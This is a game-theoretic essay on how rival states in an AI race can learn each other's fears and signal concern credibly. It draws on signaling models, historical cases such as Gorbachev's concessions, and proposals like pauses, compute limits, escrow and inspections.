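Even modest evidence can change a rival's behavior if a state's reputation for hawkishness is close to the threshold. Suppose each government sees a 70% chance that the other is hawkish, so worried states on both sides hold back. An alarmed public debate then begins in Washington, and Beijing thinks such a debate is twice as likely if Washington is worried as if it is hawkish. Beijing's estimate that Washington is hawkish falls to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 2), or about 54%. This is just below the threshold of 5/9, so a worried Beijing now races, and a worried Washington's payoff falls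 from −0.98 to −1.4. If Beijing had started at 80%, its estimate would have fallen only to 67%, and a worried Beijing would still have held back.

This calculation assumes that a state's alarm is good evidence of its type, which is doubtful. The hawkish state in the running example could also have an anxious debate, since it sees a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe in a mutual race. To identify a chicken type, a rival has to learn whether the government thinks a mutual race is worse than being left behind, and a general debate about AI risk may not reveal that.

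The same debates may also include warnings about losing. If losing is worth −2 to the chicken type instead of −1, its P becomes −2.2 and its S becomes −2.35, which makes it hawkish even though its estimates of catastrophe have not changed. A foreign government that noticed the state's fear of catastrophe but not its fear of losing would wrongly expect it to hold back.

An alarmed state might also be an assurance type, which races if it expects its rival to race. A chicken-type rival that assumed this state would give way because it was afraid could start the mutual race it most wanted to avoid.

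Public opinion does not always decide policy, either. A leader may be less worried than the voters, or may gain privately from racing, so a rival could follow every public argument and still misjudge the leader. Baliga and Sjöström note how hard it is for outsiders to judge what a leader suffers from international condemnation. They cite Russia after it annexed Crimea, when its economy was in trouble but President Putin was very popular.

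The objection is strongest when only one side's beliefs are visible. Suppose Washington's debates do reveal that it is a chicken type, while Beijing keeps its beliefs hidden and Washington thinks there is a 60% chance that Beijing is hawkish. Washington then holds back, and Beijing races whether or not it is worried. Secrecy gives a worried Beijing the advantage without requiring it to claim to be fearless.

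A state can also admit its fear and still leave the rival to make the dangerous choice. Baliga and Sjöström repeat Schelling's account of an exchange during the Berlin crisis, in which Khrushchev told an American visitor that Berlin was not worth a war to the United States. Asked whether it was worth one to the Soviet Union, he said no, but pointed out that the Americans were the ones who would have to cross a frontier. Khrushchev did not need to seem willing to fight over Berlin, because Soviet forces already occupied East Germany and the West would have had to make the next move.

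## What does one state learn from watching the other race?

In the games described so far, each state knows only the odds that its rival is of each type. Real governments watch each other for years and can revise those odds. A rival's behaviour may show how worried it is. It may also give some indication of how dangerous AI is, because the rival may have evidence that the observing state lacks.

### What racing and restraint reveal about the rival

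An action reveals a state's type only if other types would have acted differently. In the running example, an assurance type holds back only if it sees at least a 44% chance that its rival is also an assurance type. If two assurance types each put that chance at 40%, both race. A hawkish state would have raced too, so watching the rival race leaves each state's estimate at 40%. If they play again, they will race again, and neither will ever see evidence that its mistrust was misplaced.

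If trust is 60% and both states expect assurance types to hold back and hawkish types to race, each state learns the other's type after one round. Trust rises to 100% if the rival holds back and falls to zero if it races. If both states instead expect every type to race, they learn nothing from seeing each other race, and trust stays at 60%.

If each state is either a chicken type or a hawkish type, their actions reveal more about their types when they distrust each other more. When each state thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival is hawkish, chicken types hold back and hawkish types race, so each state can tell its rival's type from whether it races. When the chance is only 20%, chicken types race 44% of the time in the symmetric equilibrium, so a state that sees its rival race raises its estimate that the rival is hawkish to only 36%.

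### Mistrust, misperception and misunderstanding

States also misread each other's actions. Acemoglu and Wolitzky distinguish three ways in which poor information can cause conflict:

- Mistrust is uncertainty about a rival's preferences or capabilities.
- Misperception is imperfect observation of what the rival does.
- Misunderstanding is uncertainty about what the rival has perceived, or how much it now trusts you.

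Washington mistrusts Beijing if it doubts that Beijing fears a catastrophe. It misperceives Beijing if it mistakes a real slowdown for concealment. A misunderstanding follows if Beijing doesn't know Washington has read the slowdown this way. Acemoglu and Wolitzky give the example of Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan as Speaker of the US House, which most Americans thought was consistent with the status quo but China considered a significant escalation.

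The model is a game that two states play repeatedly. In each round, one state moves first and the other responds, and they take turns going first. A state always recognizes racing but sometimes mistakes restraint for racing. Types never change, and each state considers only its payoff in the current round.

Suppose two assurance types have the running example's payoffs, each thinks there is a 60% chance that the other is an assurance type, and each mistakes restraint for racing 5% of the time. A first mover then holds back if its trust is at least 19%. Washington moves first and holds back, but Beijing mistakes this for racing. Beijing's trust falls from 60% to 7%, because a hawkish state always appears to race, while an assurance type appears to race only 5% of the time. Beijing therefore races when its turn comes to move first, because its trust is now below 19%.

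If Washington knows that Beijing misread its restraint, it understands that Beijing would now race whatever Beijing's type, so its trust in Beijing stays at 60%. It holds back again the next time it moves first. Beijing has a 95% chance of reading this move correctly, and if it does, it trusts Washington completely, because no hawkish state would hold back. If Beijing makes another mistake, Washington can try again. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that when misperceptions are public in this way, two assurance types eventually settle on mutual restraint with probability 1.

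If Washington does not know about the mistake, it sees only that Beijing appears to be racing. Beijing may be hawkish, it may have misread Washington's earlier move, or Washington may be misreading Beijing now. Because the chance of at least one such misreading is just under 10%, Washington's trust in Beijing falls from 60% to 13%, and it races at its next turn. Beijing expected either type of rival to race then, so it learns nothing from the move, and both states race in every later round.

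Two states that both wanted restraint thus end up in a permanent race because of one mistake, even though neither has reasoned badly. A government could reduce this danger by telling its rival how it has interpreted the rival's moves, if the rival believed it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that helping countries recognize each other's misperceptions may be one of the most important functions of international organizations.

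Another version of the model assumes that states remember only the rival's latest move, as a later generation might know that it is in a conflict but not how it began. Conflict then comes in cycles. As the chances for an accidental start add up, the conflict becomes weaker evidence about the rival's type, and eventually a state risks holding back. In the example, this happens every four rounds. If states made mistakes only 1% of the time, they would try again only every 17 rounds, because each would think an accident less likely. Even when mistakes become extremely rare, the share of time spent in conflict does not fall to zero. This qualifies Kydd's argument that tragic spirals are uncommon, which is based on a much shorter game.

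Acemoglu and Wolitzky compare these cycles to Colombia's civil wars between Liberals and Conservatives, which began in 1851 and recurred until the parties agreed to share power in 1957. States in an AI race might not get so many chances to cooperate. If holding back once could leave a state permanently behind, public misperceptions could be as damaging as private ones.

### What a worried state should expect of its rival

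Like Baliga and Sjöström, Acemoglu and Wolitzky assume that the two states' types are independent. This is reasonable if a type is a preference, such as the hostile intent in *Demonstrating Restraint*. Learning that a state has such a preference would not change anyone's view of how dangerous AI is.

A belief about catastrophe is a claim about the world, and a rival may have good grounds for it. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be high or low, and each government has its own independent evidence, which is right 80% of the time. A government is worried if its evidence points to high risk. A worried government puts an 80% probability on high risk, so the probability that its rival is also worried is

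0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

If the two governments' fears were independent, a worried government would put the probability that its rival is also worried at only 0.5. A government with reassuring evidence puts the probability of a worried rival at 0.32. The more accurate the evidence, the more each side should expect the other to share its view.

| How often each side's evidence is right | Chance of a worried rival, for a worried state | Chance of a worried rival, for an unworried state |
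|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 52% | 48% |
| 70% | 58% | 42% |
| 80% | 68% | 32% |
| 90% | 82% | 18% |

The assurance and hawkish types in the running example could differ only in their evidence. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is either high (18.3% if one state races alone and 23.3% if both race) or low (1.7% and 6.7%). Each state weights these two cases by how likely its evidence makes them. A state with alarming evidence estimates the risks at 15% and 20%, which makes it the assurance type. A state with reassuring evidence estimates them at 5% and 10%, which makes it hawkish.

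This connection between states' fears can be enough to prevent a race. Suppose losing is worth −3 and worried states plan to hold back. If fears are independent and each state has a 50% chance of being worried, a worried state expects −1.95 from holding back and −1.55 from racing, so it races. If fears instead reflect evidence that is right 80% of the time, a worried state expects −1.15 from holding back and −1.20 from racing, so it holds back.

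There are two reasons for the change. A worried state now expects its rival to be worried too, so it is less likely to be left holding back alone. It also knows that if it raced while its rival held back, the rival's evidence must be alarming too, so the danger would be greater than its own evidence suggests.

By contrast, the more confident a chicken-type Washington was that Beijing shared its fears, the more tempted it would be to race.

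### Taking comfort from a rival's boldness

Suppose a worried state sees its rival race and believes that only states with reassuring evidence do so. Because the rival's evidence is as reliable as its own and points the other way, the worried state lowers its probability of high risk from 80% to 50% and its estimate of the lone-race risk from 15% to 10%. With the original stakes, its payoff from racing alone rises from −0.5 to 0, and it no longer prefers mutual restraint. If the rival's evidence were right 90% of the time, the worried state's probability of high risk would fall to 31% and it would become hawkish.

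Economists have described a similar inference among competing firms. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) summarizes a model by Choi in which neither firm knows how hard the first stage of a project is. One firm's early success helps the other, which learns that the stage is probably easier than it feared. AI developers could similarly learn about difficulty, but a rival's success in building a system is much weaker evidence of whether the system will stay under control.

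A state also cannot infer that its rival thinks the risk is low from seeing it race if the rival would have raced whatever its evidence. For example, two governments might both have alarming evidence but trust each other so little that each would race whatever its evidence. Neither should then change its estimate of the danger when it sees the other race. If each mistakes the other's racing for a sign of confidence, both lower their probability of high risk from 80% to 50%. If they had shared their evidence instead, both would have raised it to 94%.

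Fear can produce this kind of race. Roussel and colleagues describe two states that both accept that a mutual race will probably end in ruin, but race because they fear the rival's first-mover advantage more. In Tan's model, a larger potential catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which states deploy AI despite a negative expected value. A government would therefore be wrong to infer from such a rival's haste that the rival is confident AI is safe.

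Even when a rival's confidence is real, it can mislead a state that relies on the same source. For example, a government with reassuring evidence might put the probability of high risk at 20%. If it learns that its rival has independent reassuring evidence, it should lower this to about 6%. If both have read the same study, the estimate should stay at 20%, because lowering it would count that study twice.

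Bad news may also be harder to see than good news. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022) considers companies that cannot observe when a competitor's project breaks down or the competitor quietly gives up. A company that carries on may then win the race to complete a project that was bound to fail. In an AI race, if a developer found an alarming flaw and slowed down without announcing it, its rivals would still think it was confident.

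### When should two governments come to agree?

If a rival's beliefs are evidence, two governments that learn each other's estimates should move those estimates closer together. Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson explain in *Are Disagreements Honest?* (quoted in Econlib 2015) that someone's opinion can be very informative because it summarizes everything that person knows.

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people start with the same prior probabilities and their updated probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those updated probabilities must be equal, even if the two people received different information. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

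He illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. Two people both start out believing that every bias is equally likely, and each privately tosses the coin once. One gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other gets tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. The worried government at 80% and the unworried one at 20% would both move to 50% in the same way.

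Agreement takes longer if neither knows how much evidence the other has. Suppose each had tossed the coin four times, with three heads for one and three tails for the other. Their figures would again be 2/3 and 1/3, so neither could tell whether the other had seen one toss or four. Each might reasonably give more weight to its own tosses. By Aumann's result, they will still end up agreeing if they keep exchanging revised figures. A state that hears a foreign government put the chance of disaster at one in five likewise learns little about how much research supports that estimate.

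Two sides can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. In Aumann's example, one person's probability is 1/2 and the other's is 1/3. Each knows the other's probability, but the second is unsure whether the first knows the 1/3. Aumann notes that two people can make their probabilities common knowledge by telling each other, if they trust each other. Rivals in an AI race may lack this trust, and in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, private misperceptions can easily leave one side wrong about what the other believes.

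The theorem also requires both states to have the same priors. Harsanyi argued that rational people who had always had the same information would have no basis for assigning different probabilities. If he was right, any disagreement between Washington and Beijing about the danger comes from different evidence or from mistakes in reasoning. But suppose Washington's prior for high risk is 50% and Beijing's is 10%. Even after both saw the same alarming evidence, of a kind that is right 80% of the time, they would still disagree, with Washington at 80% and Beijing at only 31%. Washington would also have less reason to be reassured by Beijing's confidence if it thought that confidence came from a different prior.

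Aumann admitted that people who respect each other's opinions still disagree about probabilities. He thought this might count against Harsanyi's view, but not conclusively, because each person may suspect the other of systematic bias. The psychologist Amos Tversky suggested to him that people may disregard information that is unpleasant or conflicts with what they already think. A government that has staked its economic plans on AI may therefore disregard evidence that AI is dangerous, and officials who have built careers on warning about AI may disregard evidence that it is safe. Each government may see this bias in the other more easily than in itself.

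Even full agreement about the danger would leave each government guessing how much the other cared about winning.

### Why a rival discounts warnings

Governments could try to reach agreement by sharing their findings. A worried Washington would want to tell an unworried Beijing about its alarming evidence, and Beijing should then raise its probability of high risk from 20% to 50%. But Washington would gain from alarming Beijing even if its own evidence were reassuring, because a hawkish state also does better when its rival holds back. Beijing may therefore suspect that the warning is an attempt to slow it down.

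How far Beijing should discount the warning depends on how often Washington would give a false one. Suppose Washington always warns when its evidence is alarming and warns half the time when it is reassuring. A warning then raises Beijing's probability of high risk from 20% to only 27%. If Washington would warn whatever its evidence, the probability stays at 20%. Beijing should discount even a sincere and correct warning, because it cannot tell such a warning from a false one.

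A chicken type gains by seeming unafraid, but to explain why a mutual race is so dangerous, it has to reveal evidence that makes it look likely to give way. If Washington warned Beijing and Beijing believed it, Beijing could become more cautious about the technology but also less worried that Washington would keep racing.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky summarize research suggesting that mediators who only want peace may be ineffective because they have a similar credibility problem. They always tell both sides not to fight, so their advice conveys no information. A mediator who is somewhat biased towards one side and will tolerate occasional conflict can be more useful. By the same reasoning, an AI safety body's warnings carry more weight if it sometimes finds a system safe than if it objects to everything.

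Similar suspicions arise within countries. In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for slower development of frontier AI. Fudenberg and Koh record that other American AI leaders supported him and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter on the subject. Critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. Sceptics have a reason to ask for evidence beyond the firms' own word if the firms might profit, but this does not show that the danger is unreal.

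States discount a rival's evidence much less when they can check it themselves. If Washington describes an experiment in enough detail for Chinese researchers to repeat it on their own systems, Beijing can learn from the result without trusting Washington. Beijing cannot check a classified assessment this way, even if its conclusions are honest.

When evidence can be checked, however, silence also conveys information. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) analyses games between an attacker and a defender in which an AI system learns a relevant fact and can reveal it verifiably. The system cannot credibly promise to stay silent, because once it learns the fact, it has an incentive to disclose it. In some of these games, the defender is worse off than it would be without an informed system.

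A similar problem could arise between two governments if Beijing believed that Washington would publish any alarming evidence it had. Beijing would then take Washington's silence as a sign that its evidence was reassuring. If Beijing was already worried, it would lower its probability of high risk from 80% to 50%, even if Washington had stayed silent only because publication would reveal its capabilities. A government should infer less from its rival's silence when the rival might have more reasons for secrecy.

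Checking a result also does not show whether it is typical. In Aumann's example, someone who had tossed three heads and one tail could truthfully show only the tail. A government could run many safety tests and publish only the failures. Its rival could confirm every published result and still overestimate the danger, unless it also saw the tests the systems passed or ran a full set of its own.

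## Which actions show concern credibly, and what are they worth?

A government can say that it fears a catastrophe, and even publish the test results that worry it, but its rival may still be unsure what it will do. It can show concern more credibly by taking an action that a less worried government would not find worth copying, which political scientists call a costly signal. Being expensive is not enough to make an action credible, because a hawkish state may gain even more from being trusted and so be willing to take the same action.

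### Kydd's reassurance game

In 2000, Kydd worked out when such signals are possible. In his model, two states play the same kind of game twice, and each is either trustworthy (the assurance type) or untrustworthy (the hawkish type). In the first round, both choose at the same time whether to cooperate. Each then sees what the other did, revises how much it trusts the other, and chooses again. The stakes can be smaller or larger in the first round than in the second.

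Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, give the game simple payoffs, which they used in a laboratory test.

| Outcome for a state | Assurance type | Hawkish type |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate (R) | 2 | 1 |
| It defects and its rival cooperates (T) | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect (P) | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates and its rival defects (S) | −1 | −1 |

If the states played only once, an assurance type would need trust of at least 50% to cooperate. With two rounds, it can cooperate with less trust, because cooperating also shows its rival what type it is.

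Suppose trust is 40% and both rounds have equal stakes. The states expect assurance types to cooperate in the first round and hawkish types to defect. In the second round, they expect states to cooperate only if both cooperated in the first. An assurance type then gets 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × (−1) = 0.2 in the first round and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 in the second, for a total of 1.0. If it defected in the first round, it would get 0.4 in that round and nothing in the second, because its rival would think it was hawkish.

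A hawkish type gets 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 by defecting immediately. If it cooperated in the first round to win its rival's trust, it would lose 0.2 on average and then gain 0.8 by exploiting an assurance type, for a total of 0.6. Neither type wants to imitate the other, so one round reveals both.

This works only if the first-round stakes are high enough to stop hawkish types from cooperating in order to exploit their rival later, and low enough for assurance types to take the risk. With these payoffs and a trust of t below 50%, the first-round stakes must be between 2t and 2t / (1 − 2t) times the second-round stakes.

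| Trust | Lowest first-round stakes | Highest first-round stakes |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.80 | 4.00 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.11 |

There is always some range that works, which is why Kydd concluded that two trustworthy states can reassure each other however little trust they start with. Less trust calls for a smaller first step. But the range also becomes very narrow, and governments cannot measure stakes that precisely. Offensive realists call this the "Goldilocks problem". They think a gesture safe enough for a worried state to make will usually be easy enough for a hostile one to copy.

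A signal can still be informative outside the range. Yoder and Haynes explain that when trust and stakes are both low, hawkish types cooperate only some of the time, so cooperation is still partial evidence of trustworthiness. They also point out that Acharya and Ramsay's pessimistic results cover only costless talk and so do not contradict Kydd's.

Kydd's central condition is that trustworthy states must be more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. This is always true in the table above, because both types lose the same amount if their rival exploits them, but only the hawkish type gives up a gain by not exploiting its rival. In an AI race, the condition can fail because the types also disagree about how bad a mutual race would be.

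### Gorbachev's concessions

Kydd used the model to explain how Mikhail Gorbachev persuaded the West that the Soviet Union no longer wanted to expand. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, he treats the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 as the first important costly signal. Later steps included the withdrawal from Afghanistan, cuts in conventional forces and the decision to let Eastern European countries go their own way. In Kydd's account, these actions convinced sceptics because an expansionist leader would not have taken them.

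Gorbachev gave up a lot in the treaty. The two sides had destroyed more than 2,600 missiles by June 1991, and the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media puts the Soviet total at more than twice the American one. The terms also followed a proposal that Ronald Reagan had made in 1981, according to a White House statement (Reagan Library, 1988). But the British government still wanted more evidence in February 1988, when a minister told Parliament that it would judge Moscow "by deeds not words" and was waiting in particular for full withdrawal from Afghanistan (Hansard, 1988).

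In December 1988, Gorbachev announced at the United Nations that he would withdraw 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe. The Los Angeles Times' *Pursuing Breathing Space With Unilateral Arms Cuts* put this at only about 10% of the Soviet troops stationed there but more than 40% of the tank divisions. He also promised to remove assault landing and river-crossing units, which looked especially threatening to NATO. Another British minister, also in Hansard (1988), noted that the Warsaw Pact would still have about 2.5 times as many tanks and artillery pieces as NATO, down from about three times.

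The cuts therefore changed the military balance only modestly, but they fell on the forces an attacker would need most. A state planning to invade would have given up much more by making them than a state that wanted only to defend itself, so they were better evidence of Soviet aims than an equally large cut in, say, air defences.

Gorbachev thought he had to reduce military spending to reform the economy, so a less peaceful leader with the same budget might also have made some of the cuts. A pause in AI development would raise the same doubt about a country's motive if the country was short of chips or electricity.

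### The price of being believed

We can apply Kydd's condition to an AI race using the assurance and hawkish types from the running example. Suppose trust is 40%, just below the 44% that an assurance type needs. Without a signal, both types then race, and an assurance type gets −1.8.

Now suppose that each state can visibly give up a payoff of k before deciding whether to race, on a scale where winning the race is worth 1. Both states expect assurance types to make this sacrifice and hawkish types not to. They also expect that both will hold back if both have made it, and that both will race otherwise.

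With a trust of t, an assurance type that pays has a probability t of meeting another assurance type. If it does, it gets 0 instead of −1.8, so its expected gain before subtracting the cost is 1.8t, or 0.72. A hawkish type that paid would have the same chance of meeting an assurance type. It would then race alone and get 0.5 instead of −0.9, so its expected gain is 1.4t, or 0.56. Any k between 0.56 and 0.72 is therefore worth paying for an assurance type but not for a hawkish one. If k is 0.6, an assurance type's average payoff is

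−1.8 + 0.72 − 0.6 = −1.68

The signal reveals each state's type with certainty, but it improves the assurance type's payoff by only 0.12, because sending it uses up most of the benefit of being recognized. If the states could see each other's types without signaling, an assurance type's average payoff would be −1.08. Even if the signal required only the smallest sacrifice that would deter hawkish types from sending it, an assurance type would gain only 0.16.

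A credible signal requires a smaller sacrifice when trust is lower. At a trust of 10%, any sacrifice k between 0.14 and 0.18 separates the types. But the signal is then worth at most 0.04, because a state that sends it will probably find that its rival is hawkish.

Both states also have to be able to signal, because restraint requires mutual trust. If only Washington could signal, it would still distrust Beijing, so both would race and the signal would be wasted. It would also be wasted if Beijing ignored it, and there is always an equilibrium in which Beijing does.

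### When a worried state cannot outbid a hawkish one

The signal works in this example because the assurance type fears a mutual race enough to gain more from being trusted than the hawkish type gains from imitating it. This may not hold for an assurance type that is less afraid. Suppose a state puts the lone-race risk at 11% and the mutual-race risk at 13%. Its payoffs are R = 0, T = −0.10, P = −1.17 and S = −1.88, so it is still an assurance type. But it gains only 1.17t from being trusted, while a hawkish type gains 1.4t from imitating it, so a hawkish state would accept any loss that this state would accept to send the signal.

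With the example's stakes, an assurance type's gain is 9t times its mutual-race risk. This gain exceeds the hawkish type's only if the assurance type puts this risk above about 15.6%. A state can therefore be worried enough to prefer mutual restraint but not enough to prove its concern by spending money.

Suppose a few states are chicken types, and the assurance type is again the original one, with risks of 15% and 20%. A chicken type that does not pay expects its rival to race, so it holds back and gets −1.4. If it pays and meets an assurance type, it can race alone and get 0.5. Its gain from imitating is therefore 1.9t, which is more than the assurance type's 1.8t. If the cost is the same for both types, any cost high enough to deter chicken types will also deter assurance types.

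A sacrifice can still be a useful signal if a few chicken types make it along with the assurance types. Suppose 36% of states are assurance types, 4% are chicken types and 60% are hawkish. A required sacrifice of 0.5 would deter the hawkish types, and one in ten of the states that made it would be a chicken type. An assurance type could accept those odds, but it would sometimes hold back while its rival raced ahead.

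Spending money cannot separate chicken types from assurance types because it mainly shows how much a state fears both sides racing, and in the example both types put the risk of catastrophe in that case at 20%. They differ on the risk of racing alone, which the assurance type puts at 15% and the chicken type at only 5%. To distinguish them, a signal must show that a state fears racing even when its rival holds back.

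A penalty for racing can separate the assurance type from the hawkish and chicken types. Suppose two states that have both made a sacrifice to show concern also lose 0.3 if they then race each other. An assurance type does not plan to race, so its gain from being trusted stays at 1.8t, where t is the level of trust. The hawkish type's gain falls to 1.1t and the chicken type's to 1.6t. Only the assurance type now gains from making a sacrifice between 1.6t and 1.8t, which is between 0.64 and 0.72 when trust is 40%.

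If the penalty is more than 0.5, all three types do better by holding back, whatever they expect the rival to do. The states then don't need the payment or information about each other's type, and neither incurs the penalty. This amounts to an enforceable agreement, so someone must be able to detect racing and impose the penalty.

A state can also give up its ability to race. If its rival holds back, a hawkish or chicken type then loses the 0.5 it could have gained by racing alone, but an assurance type loses nothing. If an assurance-type Washington visibly dismantles its ability to race before Beijing decides, it becomes the first mover described earlier, and an assurance-type Beijing holds back too. At a trust of 40%, if all rivals that aren't assurance types are hawkish, Washington's average payoff is −1.32.

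This is better than the −1.68 Washington would get by spending money, but it exposes Washington to its worst outcome 60% of the time. The danger is smaller if both states simultaneously give up their ability to race, or if each gives it up a little at a time and waits for the other to follow.

### Four kinds of cost

International relations scholars classify costly signals by when a state incurs the cost and whether its later behaviour changes that cost. James Fearon distinguished tying hands from sunk costs in 1997, and Kai Quek added installment and reducible costs in 2021. Imbrie and colleagues cited Quek's scheme in 2023, and Patell and Guest use it in *Demonstrating Restraint* to ask how the United States could reassure its adversaries about powerful AI. The table adds possible signals of concern about racing.

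| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Example from other policy areas | Possible signal in an AI race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its commitment | A public promise that voters would punish a leader for breaking | A law on frontier developers that would be embarrassing to repeal |
| Sunk | Immediately, whatever it does later | Mobilizing troops | Time lost to a pause in training |
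| Installment | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a nuclear base abroad | Continuing inspections and safety compliance |
| Reducible | Immediately, but it can recover some of the cost by acting as it signalled | Building bomb shelters, which reduce losses if war comes | Chips held abroad under a verified compute limit |

Many actions combine several kinds of signal. Mobilizing troops costs money immediately and also changes what the state would gain from fighting. A law regulating AI developers can impose compliance costs every year and politically damage any leader who repeals it.

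Patell and Guest are pessimistic about sunk and installment costs. In their model, the United States is either restrained or aggressive, and a rival that fears for its sovereignty can start a preventive war before the United States gets a decisive advantage. Suppose the United States would lose 2 in that war, and an aggressive United States would gain 5 by dominating its rival. A restrained United States would then accept a sunk cost of up to 2 to avoid war, but an aggressive one would accept up to 7, so the rival can't use sunk costs to tell them apart.

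Tying hands can work in the same example if breaking the promise would lower the American payoff by at least 5. Both types then make the promise and keep it, so the rival can rely on it without learning anything about American intentions.

The hidden type in Patell and Guest's model is an intention, not a belief about catastrophe, so their result on sunk costs does not apply to every AI signal. Their model resembles the case with risks of 11% and 13%, where the hawkish type has more to gain from being trusted. When the mutual-race risk is 20%, the assurance type has more to gain, and a sunk cost can show concern credibly.

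### Laws, pauses, inspections and compute limits

A domestic law might require frontier developers to test their systems for dangerous behaviour and stop work if they find it. If the law applies whether or not a rival is racing, it suggests that the government is worried about the technology itself, which distinguishes an assurance type from a chicken type.

Such laws may also be less risky than arms reductions. According to Penn State's summary, *McManus Publishes Article in APSR*, "The Domestic Sources of International Trust" by Roseanne McManus and her coauthors argues that domestic policies can show a state's international intentions without exposing it to exploitation by a rival. Gorbachev, for example, released the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov from internal exile a year before he signed the INF Treaty. The United States could not have exploited this as it could have exploited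 a gap in Soviet defences.

This argument is weaker for AI laws that slow developers down, because a rival that keeps racing gains ground. A law that only requires developers to report accidents carries less of this risk, but a hawkish government might also pass it to satisfy voters or protect consumers. A hawkish government also gives up little by passing a law that restricts private companies but leaves military laboratories free to train the same systems.

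A developer that pauses training loses time it cannot get back, but it keeps its computers and staff. A hawkish government might therefore pause for a few weeks if doing so persuaded its rival to stop for much longer.

Kydd's two-round game shows how large a trial pause would have to be to clearly reveal who was worried. Here, the first round is a smaller version of the race in the running example, with every payoff reduced in the same proportion. At a trust of 20%, a hawkish type would imitate an assurance type at least some of the time unless the trial had at least 56% of the stakes of the main race. At a trust of 40%, the trial would need higher stakes than the main race. Short pauses would therefore not clearly reveal who was worried in this example, but they could still provide some evidence or give inspectors practice.

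Admitting inspectors carries a different risk, because they may learn secrets that help a rival catch up. A state that is far ahead has more to lose from this than one that is behind, however worried each is. Willingness to admit inspectors may therefore be better evidence of a state's position in the race than of its fear of catastrophe. Inspections are more useful for checking other commitments, such as a limit on computing power.

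A verified compute limit comes closest to giving up the ability to race. A state that agreed to keep its largest data centres below the scale needed for frontier training would lose the chance to race ahead of a rival that held back, which a hawkish or chicken type values and an assurance type does not. The signal is stronger if the limit would take months to reverse, for example because the state dismantled equipment instead of just switching it off.

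Patell and Guest suggest putting resources in escrow, where a third party holds them as security for a promise. A state could keep many of its AI chips in a country it had little control over and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. Patell and Guest designed this arrangement to stop a state from using AI against its adversaries, so it would still let the state train AI on the chips. To discourage racing, the host would also have to know how the state was using the chips and be able to cut off large training runs.

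### When power or beliefs change

A signal that is convincing today may mean little later. One reason is what Patell and Guest call the "power shift problem". A state with powerful AI would face different temptations and constraints, so its present behaviour may be a poor guide to how it would act then. Another reason is that a penalty that looks large today might look trivial after AI has produced enormous economic growth.

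In the running example, a penalty of 0.6 stops a hawkish type from racing alone, because it would gain only 0.5 by doing so. If the value of winning rose from 1 to 2, that gain would rise to 0.95 × 2 − 0.45 = 1.45, and the penalty would no longer deter it.

Political penalties may weaken for other reasons. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the United States seemed to benefit. Other countries might also be unable to punish a state that had become overwhelmingly powerful.

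Escrow could provide a larger material penalty, but its terms would be hard to set. If the third party returned the assets on a fixed date, an aggressive state could wait until then to act. The state might also be strong enough to take the assets back by force. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or using assets that AI could not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artifacts.

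The "type shift problem," which Jervis raised, is that a rival may turn aggressive later. Leaders may become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach, so appointing cautious officials is a weak signal on its own. Patell and Guest think continued diplomacy can help because it keeps giving the rival new evidence of the state's intentions.

Types are especially likely to shift when they are beliefs about risk, because a reasonable government should change its estimate as it learns more. Suppose a safety advance leads an assurance type to lower its lone-race risk from 15% to 9% and its mutual-race risk from 20% to 14%. Its payoff from racing alone rises from −0.5 to 0.1, so it is now hawkish, though it may have been sincere when it signalled its concern. A rival that wants lasting restraint therefore needs a commitment that would still hold after good news about safety, or at least a warning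 before the state withdraws from it.

The power shift problem may be less severe when states signal fear of catastrophe than when they signal the intentions Patell and Guest study. A promise not to dominate others matters most after a state has won, when its rivals may be unable to punish it for breaking the promise, while a promise not to race matters earlier, when a rival can still respond by racing too. However, the promise not to race becomes harder to keep as the state gets closer to winning and needs less time to finish.

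### What verification can show

Verification can establish whether a state is keeping a commitment, but not why. Inspectors might confirm that a data centre is idle, but the government could have shut it down because it fears a catastrophe, lacks electricity, is replacing the chips or is waiting for a better moment to race. Its rival still has to infer from the government's actions how much it fears a catastrophe.

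The strength of that inference depends on how often other types would pass the same inspection. Suppose trust is 40%, every assurance type accepts a verified limit, and some hawkish types also appear to comply by keeping projects secret.

| Share of hawkish types that appear to comply | Trust after a successful inspection |
|---|---|
| 100% | 40% |
| 80% | 45% |
| 50% | 57% |
| 10% | 87% |

Even a weak inspection system can matter when trust is close to the threshold. If 80% of hawkish types could pass, a successful inspection would still raise trust just above the 44% that the assurance type needs. If losing the race were worth −3, the state would need 72% trust, and inspection would suffice only if no more than about a quarter of hawkish types could pass. Patell and Guest similarly argue that when an adversary is uncertain about American intentions, restraint that modestly increases its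 confidence may be enough to avert a preventive war.

Inspectors would have to check both that known facilities complied with the limit and that there were no secret ones. The second task is harder, because failing to find a secret facility does not prove there is none. Patell and Guest think ruling out secret data centres might require tracking large amounts of computing power throughout a country. Governments might resist this for fear of revealing how to build more capable systems.

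The inspectors also need to be believed, and the earlier doubts about mediators who only want peace apply to them too. *The Honest Broker* (Kydd 2005) adds that when two sides meet only once, a credible mediator must prefer no cooperation to one side exploiting the other. By the same reasoning, an AI inspection agency should prefer letting an agreement collapse to certifying a state that is cheating.

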